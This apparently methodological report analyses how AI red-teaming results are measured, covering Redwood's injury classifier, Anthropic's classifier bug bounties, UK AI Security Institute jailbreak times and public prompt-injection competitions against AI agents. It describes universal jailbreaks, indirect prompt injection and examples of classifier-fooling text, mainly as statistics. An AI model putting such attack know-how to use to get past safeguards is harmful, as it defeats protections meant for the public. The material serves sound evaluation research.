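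The switch to a stronger target produced an ordinary before-and-after comparison of its own. Time per attack rose from 13 minutes to 22 after the researchers retrained the model. Because contractors were getting better over the same period, the true gain from that retraining may have been larger than the 1.7-fold rise suggests. (These figures involve different models and a looser cut-off, so they can't be set beside the later 13 and 26 minutes.)

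A change of tools would have distorted the results just as badly if the researchers had tested the models in sequence. Redwood's contractors wrote attacks by hand early in the project and got the editing tool later. Based on the study's actual measurements, testing the baseline by hand and the final classifier with the tool would have given times of 20 minutes and then 26, an apparent gain of 30%.

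### Old failures or new ones

Time per break doesn't show whether retraining removed weaknesses or replaced them with others. To find out, the researchers took the attacks made on each classifier and ran them against the other three, which produced a cross-evaluation table like the one in the hate-speech project.

Every classifier fails on all the attacks aimed at it, because contractors could submit only attacks that fooled it. Those results therefore can't be used to compare the classifiers, but results on attacks aimed at other versions can. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, while attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions.

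Two equally robust classifiers with different weaknesses would each have caught many of the attacks aimed at the other. The lopsided result suggests that the final classifier's weaknesses were mostly a subset of the baseline's. Ziegler and colleagues also concluded that most of its failures had existed before the extra training, and that the training had created few new ones.

This is more convincing because contractors tended to stop as soon as the score dropped below the cut-off. An attack that only just fools one classifier should often fail on another because their scores differ a little, which may explain some of the final classifier's success against old attacks. But the attacks on the final classifier had also only just succeeded, and nearly all of them also fooled the earlier classifiers.

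### Tricks that carry over from one day to the next

The same lopsided pattern points to a weakness in the rotation. The tricks a contractor learns in a day on the final classifier probably also work on the baseline, while those learned in a day on the baseline mostly fail on the final classifier. So contractors would arrive at the baseline better prepared, which would make it look weaker than it is and exaggerate the benefit of the extra training.

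The effect is probably modest. Suppose contractors normally needed 14 minutes to break the baseline, but only 11 on the day after attacking the final classifier. With four classifiers in random order, about a third of baseline days would follow a day on the final one, so the baseline average would be about 13 minutes. The true gain would be 1.9-fold rather than the measured twofold. The bias would be larger if contractors remembered the tricks for the rest of the fortnight, as they may well have done.

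Drug trials deal with this problem by leaving a gap between treatments so that the first can wear off, but contractors would still remember successful attacks after a weekend away. A study could instead compare only the first day of each contractor's rotation, before anything had carried over. This would use only about a fourteenth of the data, so the estimate would be imprecise, but a very different ratio on first days would be a warning that carryover had affected the full result.

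The researchers kept contractors on one classifier for a whole day to give them time to learn its particular weaknesses, as a real attacker would. Switching classifiers after every snippet would have balanced the carry-over better, but it would have measured how well each classifier resists people with little experience attacking it.

### Breaks that became less serious

Counting breaks gives a vague hint of injury the same weight as a graphic death. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the more robust classifiers. Their instructions encouraged this, because the surest way to lower the score was to make the injury less obvious. Checkers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks in the evaluation, compared with 0.39% of ordinary snippets.

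One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. Attacks on the better-trained classifiers scored somewhat lower. The most severe attack on the baseline has one character remind another that he has only one hand, implying that he lost the other. The most severe attack on the final classifier has a woman in the afterlife see her father smiling at her, implying that he has died. This is weak evidence because it comes from one judge and ten attacks per classifier, but it agrees with what the researchers had noticed during the project.

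A labelling mistake made the problem worse. Checkers could answer "Unsure" while the researchers collected training data, but not during the evaluation, because of a misunderstanding with the supplier. Many doubtful cases therefore counted as breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the breaks on the baseline were clear injuries, but only 60% of those on the final classifier were. The time per clear injury would then have risen from about 16 minutes to 43, a gain of 2.7 times instead of two. If doubtful cases did make up a larger share of the breaks on the final classifier, the published doubling understates its improvement against clear injuries.

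### What the contractors didn't find

But the final classifier could still miss an unambiguous injury. Using the same tool, one of the researchers spent about an hour on a story about a couple in a garden, and got past the classifier with a final sentence that began, "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". The rest of the sentence was about camouflaged ships and espionage. Ziegler and colleagues called the dependence on particular attackers a serious limitation, and attributed the researchers' success partly to their use of different methods from the contractors.

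This doesn't undermine the comparison between classifiers, because the same contractors attacked all four, but it does limit the claim to attackers like them. The researcher's hour also can't be compared with the contractors' 26 minutes, because the researcher was looking for worse failures. To learn whether the extra training had also made graphic failures harder to find, Redwood would have needed to include researchers in the rotation.

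Tests on ordinary stories could not show which classifier was better. Without a filter, 2.4% of the proposed sentences described someone being injured. The estimated rate fell to 3 in 100,000 with the baseline classifier as a filter and 2.2 in 100,000 with the final one. Both confidence intervals start at zero and overlap almost entirely, because each estimate is based on two missed injuries. Detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 in 100,000 with 80% reliability would take about 1.6 million labelled sentences for each classifier. Attackers could tell the classifiers apart in two weeks, but only by producing text that the story generator would hardly ever write.

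### Redwood's reassessment

In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler, the study's lead author, called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. He said the extra training had helped against the kinds of attack the classifier had trained on, but probably not much against others. He thought the contractors had relied on a handful of similar strategies and left many other possible attacks untried. He also regretted using such a broad definition of injury for the evaluation, and would have preferred to train on a broad definition and test on a narrow one.

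In a later public reassessment, Redwood's researchers said that their first announcement had been too positive and that they had not produced a robust classifier. They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot telltale signs of their own attacks.

That suspicion is plausible. Repeated word substitution produces strange prose. In the recorded 23-minute attack, a character's binoculars became a rifle, and the text gained the line "I Can't hardly process it". A classifier could learn to flag text like this without getting better at recognising injuries, and its performance on ordinary stories would not suffer, because such sentences are rare there. It would also catch most old attacks when the researchers replayed them. The similar doubling without the tool is slight evidence against this explanation, but the final classifier had also trained on handwritten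 attacks, so it could have learned to recognise those as well.

Rotating the attackers controls for who attacks and when, but not for how closely the test attacks resemble the training attacks. To measure the effect of that resemblance, the study would have needed held-out attackers using methods the classifier had never seen.

The researchers also blamed the small size of their models. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, a classifier trained on these attacks still labelled more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted attacks harmless, although most such attacks did contain injuries. Training had raised the scores enough to cross a cut-off of 0.2%, but the classifier still assigned a low probability to an injury. Later work gives some support to the idea that a larger model would have learned more. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that models trained on attacks were clearly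 more robust at larger sizes, while models trained only on clean data improved little with size.

The researchers also regretted that Redwood had updated the target only once while contractors were attacking with the tool, so they could keep using tactics that already worked. They thought that retraining after many small batches of attacks would have forced contractors to find new tactics. It would also have produced many more versions to compare. Fourteen days gave each contractor at least three days on each of four classifiers, but with ten classifiers, each contractor would have had only one day on some of them.

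## Hours to a break: Anthropic's attack programmes and the UK AI Security Institute

Redwood's contractors needed less than an hour on average to break even the strongest injury classifier. The safeguards on leading chatbots take much longer to break, and attackers can spend thousands of hours without finding the kind of break that worries developers most. Researchers therefore usually report hours of effort instead of a fooling rate.

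Two organisations have published such figures for several systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruits large groups of attackers and counts the breaks they find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for serious risks, has its own experts attack a system and records how long they take to break it.

Anthropic's attack programmes and the UK AI Security Institute both look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get a model to answer forbidden questions across a whole field, such as chemical weapons. Someone with a universal jailbreak effectively has a model without safeguards in that field.

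### Six programmes, six systems

Anthropic's defence relies on classifiers that monitor a conversation and stop it if it becomes dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described an invitation-only bug bounty on a prototype. They received 800 applications, had a Claude model grade them for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Attackers had to find a single method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

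In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a later version for a week and published the results in a web post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on attacks against four more systems.

| Programme and system | Participants | Estimated hours | Top prize | Confirmed universal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty: prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active | 4,720 | $15,000 | 0 |
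| Public demonstration: later version on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 339 | 3,700 | $20,000 | 1 |
| Separate input and output classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | Not reported | $25,000 | 4 |
| Single "exchange" classifier on Claude Opus 4 | Not reported | Not reported | $25,000 or more | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Not reported | Not reported | $35,000 | 0 |
| Production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reported | 1,736 | $35,000 | 0 |

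Some of these counts depend on definitions. One report in the invited bounty looked like a universal break, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the software around the classifiers and didn't count it. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. In a 2026 summary, Anthropic wrote that a "bug bounty program" had produced one universal break. According to its 2025 post, that break happened in the public demonstration. Someone who reads only the summary could attribute the break to the wrong attackers and the wrong system.

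Both the attackers and the system changed between the first two programmes. Most participants in the invitation-only bounty had attacked language models before, while anyone could join the demonstration. Bounty participants had two months and, for most of that time, could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Demonstration participants had a week, but an automatic grader checked their answers as they went, which Anthropic thought made attacks easier. They also faced eight questions instead of ten.

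The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for everyday use. Anthropic then developed a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The looser safeguards, the faster feedback and the different attackers could each explain why only the demonstration produced a universal break.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the later programmes partway through. Before testing the two-stage system, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize, cut the rewards for less universal methods, and gave attackers practice questions with marking guides. Attackers found five universal breaks in the two programmes before these changes and none in the two after. The bigger prize and the practice material should have made universal breaks more likely, so finding none counts in favour of the newer systems. But the new questions may have been harder,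 and they don't report how many attackers had taken part in earlier programmes.

### Bounds and comparisons for rare breaks

A programme that finds no break can still be used to estimate an upper bound on how often breaks occur. Suppose every hour of attack has the same small chance of producing one. If the average rate is r breaks per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N per hour. If attackers find one break in N hours, the bound is about 4.7/N per hour.

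| Programme | Hours | Universal breaks | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,570 hours |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Production system | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |

Attackers found no universal breaks in the production system, but they worked less than half as long as the demonstration's attackers, so the bound on its break rate is weaker. The hours are also uncertain. For the invited bounty, Sharma and colleagues counted the blocks of time in which each person sent a query, and set the block length to match the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which would put the bound between one break per 1,080 hours and one per 2,470.

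If two programmes had the same true rate of breaks per hour, the chance of a break occurring in one of them would equal that programme's share of the total hours. The demonstration accounted for 3,700 of the 8,420 hours in the first two programmes, so a single break would have had a 44% chance of occurring there. The difference between no breaks and one is therefore no evidence that the later system was weaker.

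Anthropic judged a second method in the demonstration to be borderline universal. If that method counts, the chance of both universal breaks falling in the demonstration is 19%. There would have to be at least four universal breaks for the chance of all of them falling there to be below 5%. Four participants got through all eight questions, but two of them used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal. The bounty's count of zero covers only single methods that answered every question, so it is not comparable with the count of four participants.

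The result for the production system is also inconclusive. If both systems had the same true rate of universal breaks, the only one found in those two programmes would still have had a 68% chance of occurring in the demonstration.

Less complete breaks are more common, so counting them gives more information. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk breaks, in which the model answered at least six of the eight questions in enough detail, and divided that count by the number of attempts.

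| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The production system's break rate is about a quarter of the first system's. But if the two were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of the production system having at most one of their 14 combined breaks. Under the same assumption, the exchange classifier would have a 25% chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed.

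The three newer systems together had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 4.5% of the time, and the fall from five universal breaks to none about 4.8% of the time. Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the groupings were chosen after the results were known. They also assume that the breaks were independent. If each high-risk method appeared in about two reports, the 4.5% would rise to roughly 12%.

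The figures suggest that attackers broke the newer systems less often, but there are too few breaks to rank those systems. Even if the fall in the rate is real, better classifiers might not fully explain it. In the last two programmes, attackers earned less for methods that answered only six or seven questions, so they had less reason to develop or report them.

Attempts are also an imperfect measure of effort. Attackers made about 114 attempts per hour on the production system, compared with roughly 80 in the demonstration, and faster attempts can lower the success rate per attempt without any change in the model. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those using the programme for other purposes, so the system's refusals help determine which attempts count.

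They avoided these problems in a separate test by running different classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 stored exchanges, all from held-out attackers. One classifier, which reads the guarded model's internal activity and takes very little compute, let through about 1.4% of the attacks and almost matched a much larger classifier. But because the set was fixed, the attackers couldn't adapt to each classifier.

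### An expert's hour and a visitor's hour

The 3/N bound applies only to future attackers who resemble the original ones. Suppose experts find a universal break once in 200 hours on average, and casual visitors once in 20,000. If visitors contributed all 3,000 hours of a programme, it would have an 86% chance of finding nothing. The developer would then calculate an upper bound of one break per 1,000 hours from that null result, but experts would break the system five times as often. If experts contributed 300 of the 3,000 hours, the chance of finding nothing would drop to about 19%.

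If visitors have almost no chance of success, only the expert hours should count towards N. In the mixed example, 300 expert hours without a break would give a bound of one break per 100 hours of expert work. A developer could report hours separately by level of experience, but Anthropic's published totals combine them.

How the hours are divided among people also matters, because attackers often need a long time to develop a method. In the programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people reported spending an average of 27 hours on each universal break. The only universal break found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If no one can find a break in less than 20 hours, 300 people working ten hours each will find nothing, but 30 people working 100 hours each may succeed, even though the formula counts both groups as 3,000 hours.

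Anthropic's first two programmes averaged about 26 hours per active participant in the invited bounty and 11 hours per participant in the demonstration, but these averages cover different kinds of participant. For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. The 339 people counted in the demonstration appear to be those who passed its first question, since Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing it.

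The demonstration also shows how much a result can depend on when a programme stops. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week. No one answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the programme had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported no universal breaks in roughly 2,600 hours, assuming participants spread their work evenly over the week.

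Since the model stayed the same, these late successes must have come from a change in the attackers. They had more time to refine their methods, and Anthropic announced the cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to keep going or brought in stronger attackers. The dates don't show which of these mattered.

The results for the two-stage system show more clearly the risk of relying on one pool of attackers. Participants in its bounty programme found no universal break in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that experts outside the programme had found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result gives a reasonable idea of what those participants could do for that reward, but not of what a well-equipped expert could do.

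### The Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute starts with expert attackers, so its hour counts don't include time spent by casual participants. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The main comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse requests.

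| System | Type of request | Time to a universal break |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested in 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 6 hours |

The third of these times comes from a separate test reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. That test concerned a different kind of request, so its result doesn't extend the first two into a trend. The kind of request can greatly affect how long a break takes. In an example from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, attacks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

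Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, but each figure is a single measurement. If breaks came at random at a constant hourly rate, the break times of two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 42 or more in about one comparison in 21. Experts probably work more systematically than that, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The type of weakness matters more. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness against the first system, so the 10 minutes exclude the time others had spent discovering it. The team had to develop a new method against the second. If someone published that method, the next attacker might need only minutes, even though the system hadn't changed. The 40-fold increase is therefore a fair measure of how much harder an expert's task had become, given what was publicly known at the time, but not of how much harder it had become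 to find a new weakness.

The Institute doesn't identify the two systems or say whether they came from the same developer, but it reports that recent systems from different developers can take very different amounts of time to break. If the two systems came from different developers, some of the increase may reflect how much each developer invested in safeguards, and the comparison wouldn't show the progress of a single product.

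### A standing team as a changing instrument

Using the same team for every test does not solve the problem of changing attackers, because the team changes too. If the Institute's experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, they would have needed about 14 hours to break the second system at their original speed. The real increase would then be 84-fold, and the published figure would understate it.

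There are good reasons to expect such a gain. By late 2025, Davies had led this work with most of the major AI companies for two years. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. New York Times journalists who visited the team watched four experts use a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express, 2026). If tools like these saved time on GPT-5.5, the six hours would understate its robustness compared with systems the team had attacked without them.

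The direction is less clear if the staff or their priorities changed. If the team had become half as fast between the first two tests, the real increase would be 21-fold rather than 42-fold. To account for the whole increase, the team would have to have become 42 times slower, which is very implausible. Changes in the team therefore make the size of the improvement uncertain but cast little doubt on whether it happened.

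The Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and roughly 100 employees in total two years later, but this growth is weak evidence of how skilled the people in any one test were. Much of what its red team published in 2026 concerned how models behave without supervision and how well companies monitor them. The team may therefore have spent less time attacking chatbot safeguards, although its publications are not a reliable measure of how it divides its time.

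The Institute's reporting works against the gain in skill, because companies try to fix the breaks it reports before the next test. Its experts are therefore not held-out attackers, and the longer time they need may overstate the improvement against other people. This can also happen while a single product is being tested. The security company Penligent, describing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, wrote that the Institute had found universal breaks for cyberattacks in every round before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI had addressed the reported attacks by then.

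The Institute discloses the expert time, the type of request, the gap between releases, and whether the team needed a new method. It also reports that the two attacks worked about equally well, so the team didn't settle for a weaker break in one test. But its discussion of the comparison doesn't cover how many people worked on each system, whether they were the same people, how experienced they were, or which tools they used. Readers can't correct the times for changes in the team without those details.

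Attacking the older system again wouldn't help much, because the team already knows how to break it. An anchor model works better when attackers can keep finding many small breaks. For universal breaks, the Institute could recruit new experts who haven't seen the earlier attacks and have them attack both systems with the same tools and time limit. Some would start with the older system and others with the newer one.

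Any such study would also need to count computing time, because seven hours of an expert's time could involve almost no automated search or a great deal of it. OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

One way to combine the two kinds of effort is to express both as a cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend on a universal jailbreak. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 on either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

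## Public attack competitions: one crowd, many models

Anthropic's bug bounty and public demonstration each tested a single system, so their results can't show how the same people would have done against a different one. In a public competition, one crowd attacks many models in the same few weeks. Attackers still learn and copy one another, but they can use what they learn on every model, so differences between the models' fooling rates depend less on when each model was attacked. However, attackers may choose their own targets, which weakens the comparison.

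### Random assignment over eight months

An early study at Anthropic avoided that weakness. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things, and collected 38,961 conversations. The assistant ran on one of twelve models, made up of four types in three sizes each. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was the same model with a prompt full of examples of good behaviour. The other two types used a scoring model that rated how harmful an answer was. With rejection sampling, the system wrote 16 answers and offered only the two rated least harmful. With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the researchers trained the assistant to write answers that scored well.

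The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they faced. But the twelve models probably weren't all available throughout the collection period, which ran from November 2021 to June 2022, so this probably wasn't a fixed-population design. The scoring model was trained on attacks against the largest prompted model, which received 17,739 of the conversations. Workers must have attacked that model before anyone could build the systems that depended on the scores, so they probably met those systems later in the period.

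The attackers also contributed very unevenly, with about 50 people making about 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis, estimating each worker's ability separately and adjusting for how harmful each attack's stated aim was and which site had supplied the worker. Their main results held, but the analysis assumed that each worker's ability stayed the same throughout, so any improvement with practice would make the later models look weaker. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because the fields listed for the released data include an anonymous worker number but no date.

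Rejection sampling was the hardest system to attack, even though practice would have made it look easier, so the finding is probably sound for these attackers. But they weren't held out from the scoring model's training data. Many of the 50 most active had probably supplied attacks used to train that model, so it could have learned their habits.

The finding that RLHF models became more robust as they grew is less certain. It appeared in the scoring model's ratings, which RLHF had trained the assistant to raise. The attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

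### Twenty-two models in four weeks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger event with a much shorter collection period. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a public platform run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. The targets were AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Attackers tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The organisers hid the models' names, offered $171,800 in prizes and added scenarios in four weekly waves.

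*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on the same platform. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A break usually counted only if the agent also gave its user no sign that anything had gone wrong.

| | Ganguli and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
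|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 324 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attacks | 38,961 conversations | About 1.8 million attempts | 271,588 attempts |
| Models | 12 | 22 | 13 |
| Period | Eight months | Four weeks | Three weeks, including a pilot |
| Breaks | Attackers rated their own success | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Adjustment for differences between attackers | Yes, in a second analysis | None | None |

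In the 2025 competition, attackers repeatedly broke every model, although Claude models resisted best. The success rate depended heavily on the type of attack. It was 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation and 27.1% for indirect ones, with an overall figure of 12.7%. (Those rates are shares of sessions, which can presumably contain several attempts. As a share of all attempts, the breaks come to about 3.4%.)

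With a gap that large, the mix of attacks can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models are equally robust and both have those two success rates. If 20% of the sessions on the first model are indirect attacks and 45% of those on the second are, their overall rates will be 10% and 15%, and the second will look much weaker because a larger share of the attacks on it were indirect.

Fooling rates in the 2026 competition ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of about 2.9 in log-odds. The best question-writing assistants in Bartolo and colleagues' study gave attackers an advantage of about 1.7, so the people attacking Gemini would have needed a far bigger advantage to explain the whole difference. The same crowd attacked both models in the same weeks, so such an advantage is very unlikely.

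Breaks made up 3.4% of attempts in the first competition and 3.2% in the second, but these rates don't show whether agents became more robust, because the crowd, the models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold competitions regularly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. That will keep the rankings current, but the organisers would also need to keep an anchor model and some of the old scenarios to measure change from one event to the next.

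### Who attacks which model, and when

Participants in the 2026 competition could switch freely between models and scenarios. The organisers gave each model a different false name for each participant and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so a participant's first choice of target was close to random. Later choices weren't, because participants could soon notice which models were easy to break.

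Prizes can influence which models attackers choose. The 2025 competition rewarded the total number of breaks, which draws people to weak models, and also the first break of a target, which draws skilled people to strong ones. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000.

Extra attempts on a model don't by themselves bias its fooling rate, but a different mix of attackers does, as it does when veterans leave between rounds. Experts who prefer to attack the stronger models make the gap between models look smaller than it is, and those who collect easy breaks from the weaker ones make it look larger.

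Dziemian and colleagues checked for uneven attention by counting each model's attackers. Most models had between 130 and 160, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher or lower rates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model's rate depends mainly on where those 50 spent their time. Averaging over attackers would stop the busiest people from dominating the result, but it wouldn't make the groups attacking different models equally skilled.

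The concentration also makes small differences less certain than the number of attempts would imply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fooling rate of 1.0%, twice that of Opus 4.5. With 12,000 independent attempts on each, the difference would be about four and a half standard errors. But if 50 people made 88% of the attempts on each model, and the results of each person's attempts were slightly correlated (0.05), the standard error would more than triple and the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The difference would be somewhat clearer if the same people attacked both models. On the same assumptions, the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be more than nine standard errors. The competition therefore gives strong evidence of differences between models at the extremes of the ranking, but much weaker evidence of differences between neighbours.

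Methods also spread between scenarios and models during an event. In the 2026 competition, one template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One person wrote all 63 successful versions. The organisers removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one word changed still counted as a new attack. A model's attack success rate could therefore depend on when and how often people used such a template against it.

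This matters most for models that join late. Zou and colleagues warn that OpenAI's o3 entered near the end of their competition, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Suppose all the models are equally robust and the crowd succeeds on 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% of attempts in four successive weeks, with the same number of attempts each week. A model present throughout will have a rate of 6%, while one that enters in the last week will have 9%. Comparing the newcomer with the other models' results from that week would remove the difference, but the published rate for o3 has no such correction.

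GPT-5.1 likewise entered the 2026 competition only for its second main wave, and its published rate appears beside rates from both waves. The bias may be small here. Across the competition, the number of breaks of each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts on it, so the crowd as a whole didn't become much more successful. However, the second wave added new scenarios, and if these were harder, they could have hidden some improvement by the attackers. Attackers also broke a few models faster for a while, possibly after someone found a method that worked well.

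The organisers could account for much of this by estimating separate effects for each attacker, scenario and week, as Ganguli and colleagues did for attackers. This would compare the same person's results against different models in the same week. It would work only where people had attacked several models, and it couldn't correct for someone trying harder against one model than another. A stricter competition would assign the targets, as Redwood did when it moved its contractors to a new classifier every day.

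### Replaying the attacks on later models

Researchers can rerun a competition's successful attacks on models built later. Every model then faces the same attacks, so changes in the attackers can't affect the comparison.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. The attacks also worked on unfamiliar models, though those models came from the same period as the attacks.

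Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks in a similar way. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. This comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because 344 of the attacks had already worked against it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks would have worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 18% against Gemini 3 Pro, so selection against the older model can't explain the difference.

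The replay has the same limit as the fixed test sets in Adversarial NLI, because nobody had adapted these attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. The result is good evidence that the newer model resists old attacks better, but a live crowd might find its particular weaknesses quickly.

Successful attacks also don't work every time. When the researchers replayed attacks on the same models they had originally succeeded against, many failed. Suppose an archive contains only attacks that succeeded once on an old model, and 55% of them succeed again when replayed on it. About 55% would also succeed on a new model with exactly the same robustness. A developer who assumed that the old model's rate was 100% would report a large improvement that hadn't happened. Replaying the attacks on both models avoids this error.

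An average success rate over an archive can also hide a model's weakness to the attacks that matter most. The 2026 archive holds 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 from Claude Opus 4.5, because there were so few to collect. Those 44 were unusually powerful, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models in the competition. If all 44 worked on a new model and no other attacks did, its overall rate would be only 1.6%. Separate rates for attacks from strong and weak models would reveal this weakness.

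Archives also lose value when developers train on them. The organisers gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights. Anthropic's share would be 1,294 of the archive's 2,679 attacks, or 48%. The organisers shared this data to support research on robustness, so training on it would be natural. If a company did so, replaying the whole archive later would partly measure how well its new model had learned those attacks. The attacks it hadn't received would make a fairer test, although some may resemble those it had.

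A single well-known attack loses its value as a test even more easily. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested eleven models against the same fixed message from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. In 949 trials per model, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for two models to 43.4% for another. The attack succeeded in 17.9% of trials against DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none against its successor, V4.1 Flash. The newer model may be more robust in general, or it may only have learned to resist this kind of message. Five of the models had rates below 1%, so the test could no longer help much in predicting which of them would best resist a new attack. The report warns that a rate of zero applies only to the attacks and settings tested.

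### Automated attackers that improve between reports

Developers can avoid stale attacks by using an automated attacker that writes new ones for each model. One example is Shade, a Gray Swan AI system that learns to attack. Dziemian and colleagues note that evaluators have used Shade on leading models, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* also lists a test with Shade among the outside evaluations of the company's Beam model before its release.

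The makers of an automated attacker can train it on new methods between one report and the next. This makes it a better guide to current threats, but a developer who compares success rates across reports will again be measuring changes in the attacker as well as the model. The effect can be large. In the CoER study, training raised automated attackers' log-odds of success against an unchanged model by about 1.1. If a company's next model were more resistant by the same amount, the company would report the same success rate as before, as in the first invented example.

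Changes in the attacker are much easier to separate from changes in the model when the attacker is software rather than a human crowd, because a saved copy of the software stays the same, whereas people learn, tire and leave. The company can run the old and new versions of the attacker on both the old and the new model, with the same number of attempts and computing budget. The results would show separately how much the attacker and the model had changed. Readers could use these results only if the report identified which version of the attacker produced each rate.

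However, the test should not rely on the old version alone. If the company used it to generate training data, the new model may resist that attacker without being much harder for anyone else to break.

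## Combining the designs in one study: a worked example

A developer can't save human attackers and reuse them unchanged, as it can with an automated attacker, but it can save the model they attacked. The hypothetical study below uses a saved model as a fixed point of comparison and combines it with methods from several earlier cases. The same people attack the saved model and the new one in random order, without knowing which is which, and half of them have never supplied training data.

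### Two rounds and one saved model

In round 1, attackers break a model on 30% of their attempts. The developer retrains it on the successful attacks, and in round 2 attackers break the new model on 30% of their attempts too, as in the first invented example.

This time, the round 2 attackers also work on the old model. Half of them took part in round 1 and half are new. Everyone spends the same time on each model and, for simplicity, makes the same number of attempts.

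| Round 2 attackers | Old model | New model | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the old rate | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 60% | 42% | 18 | 30% | 0.73 |
| New | 36% | 18% | 18 | 50% | 0.94 |
| Together | 48% | 30% | 18 | 37.5% | 0.77 |

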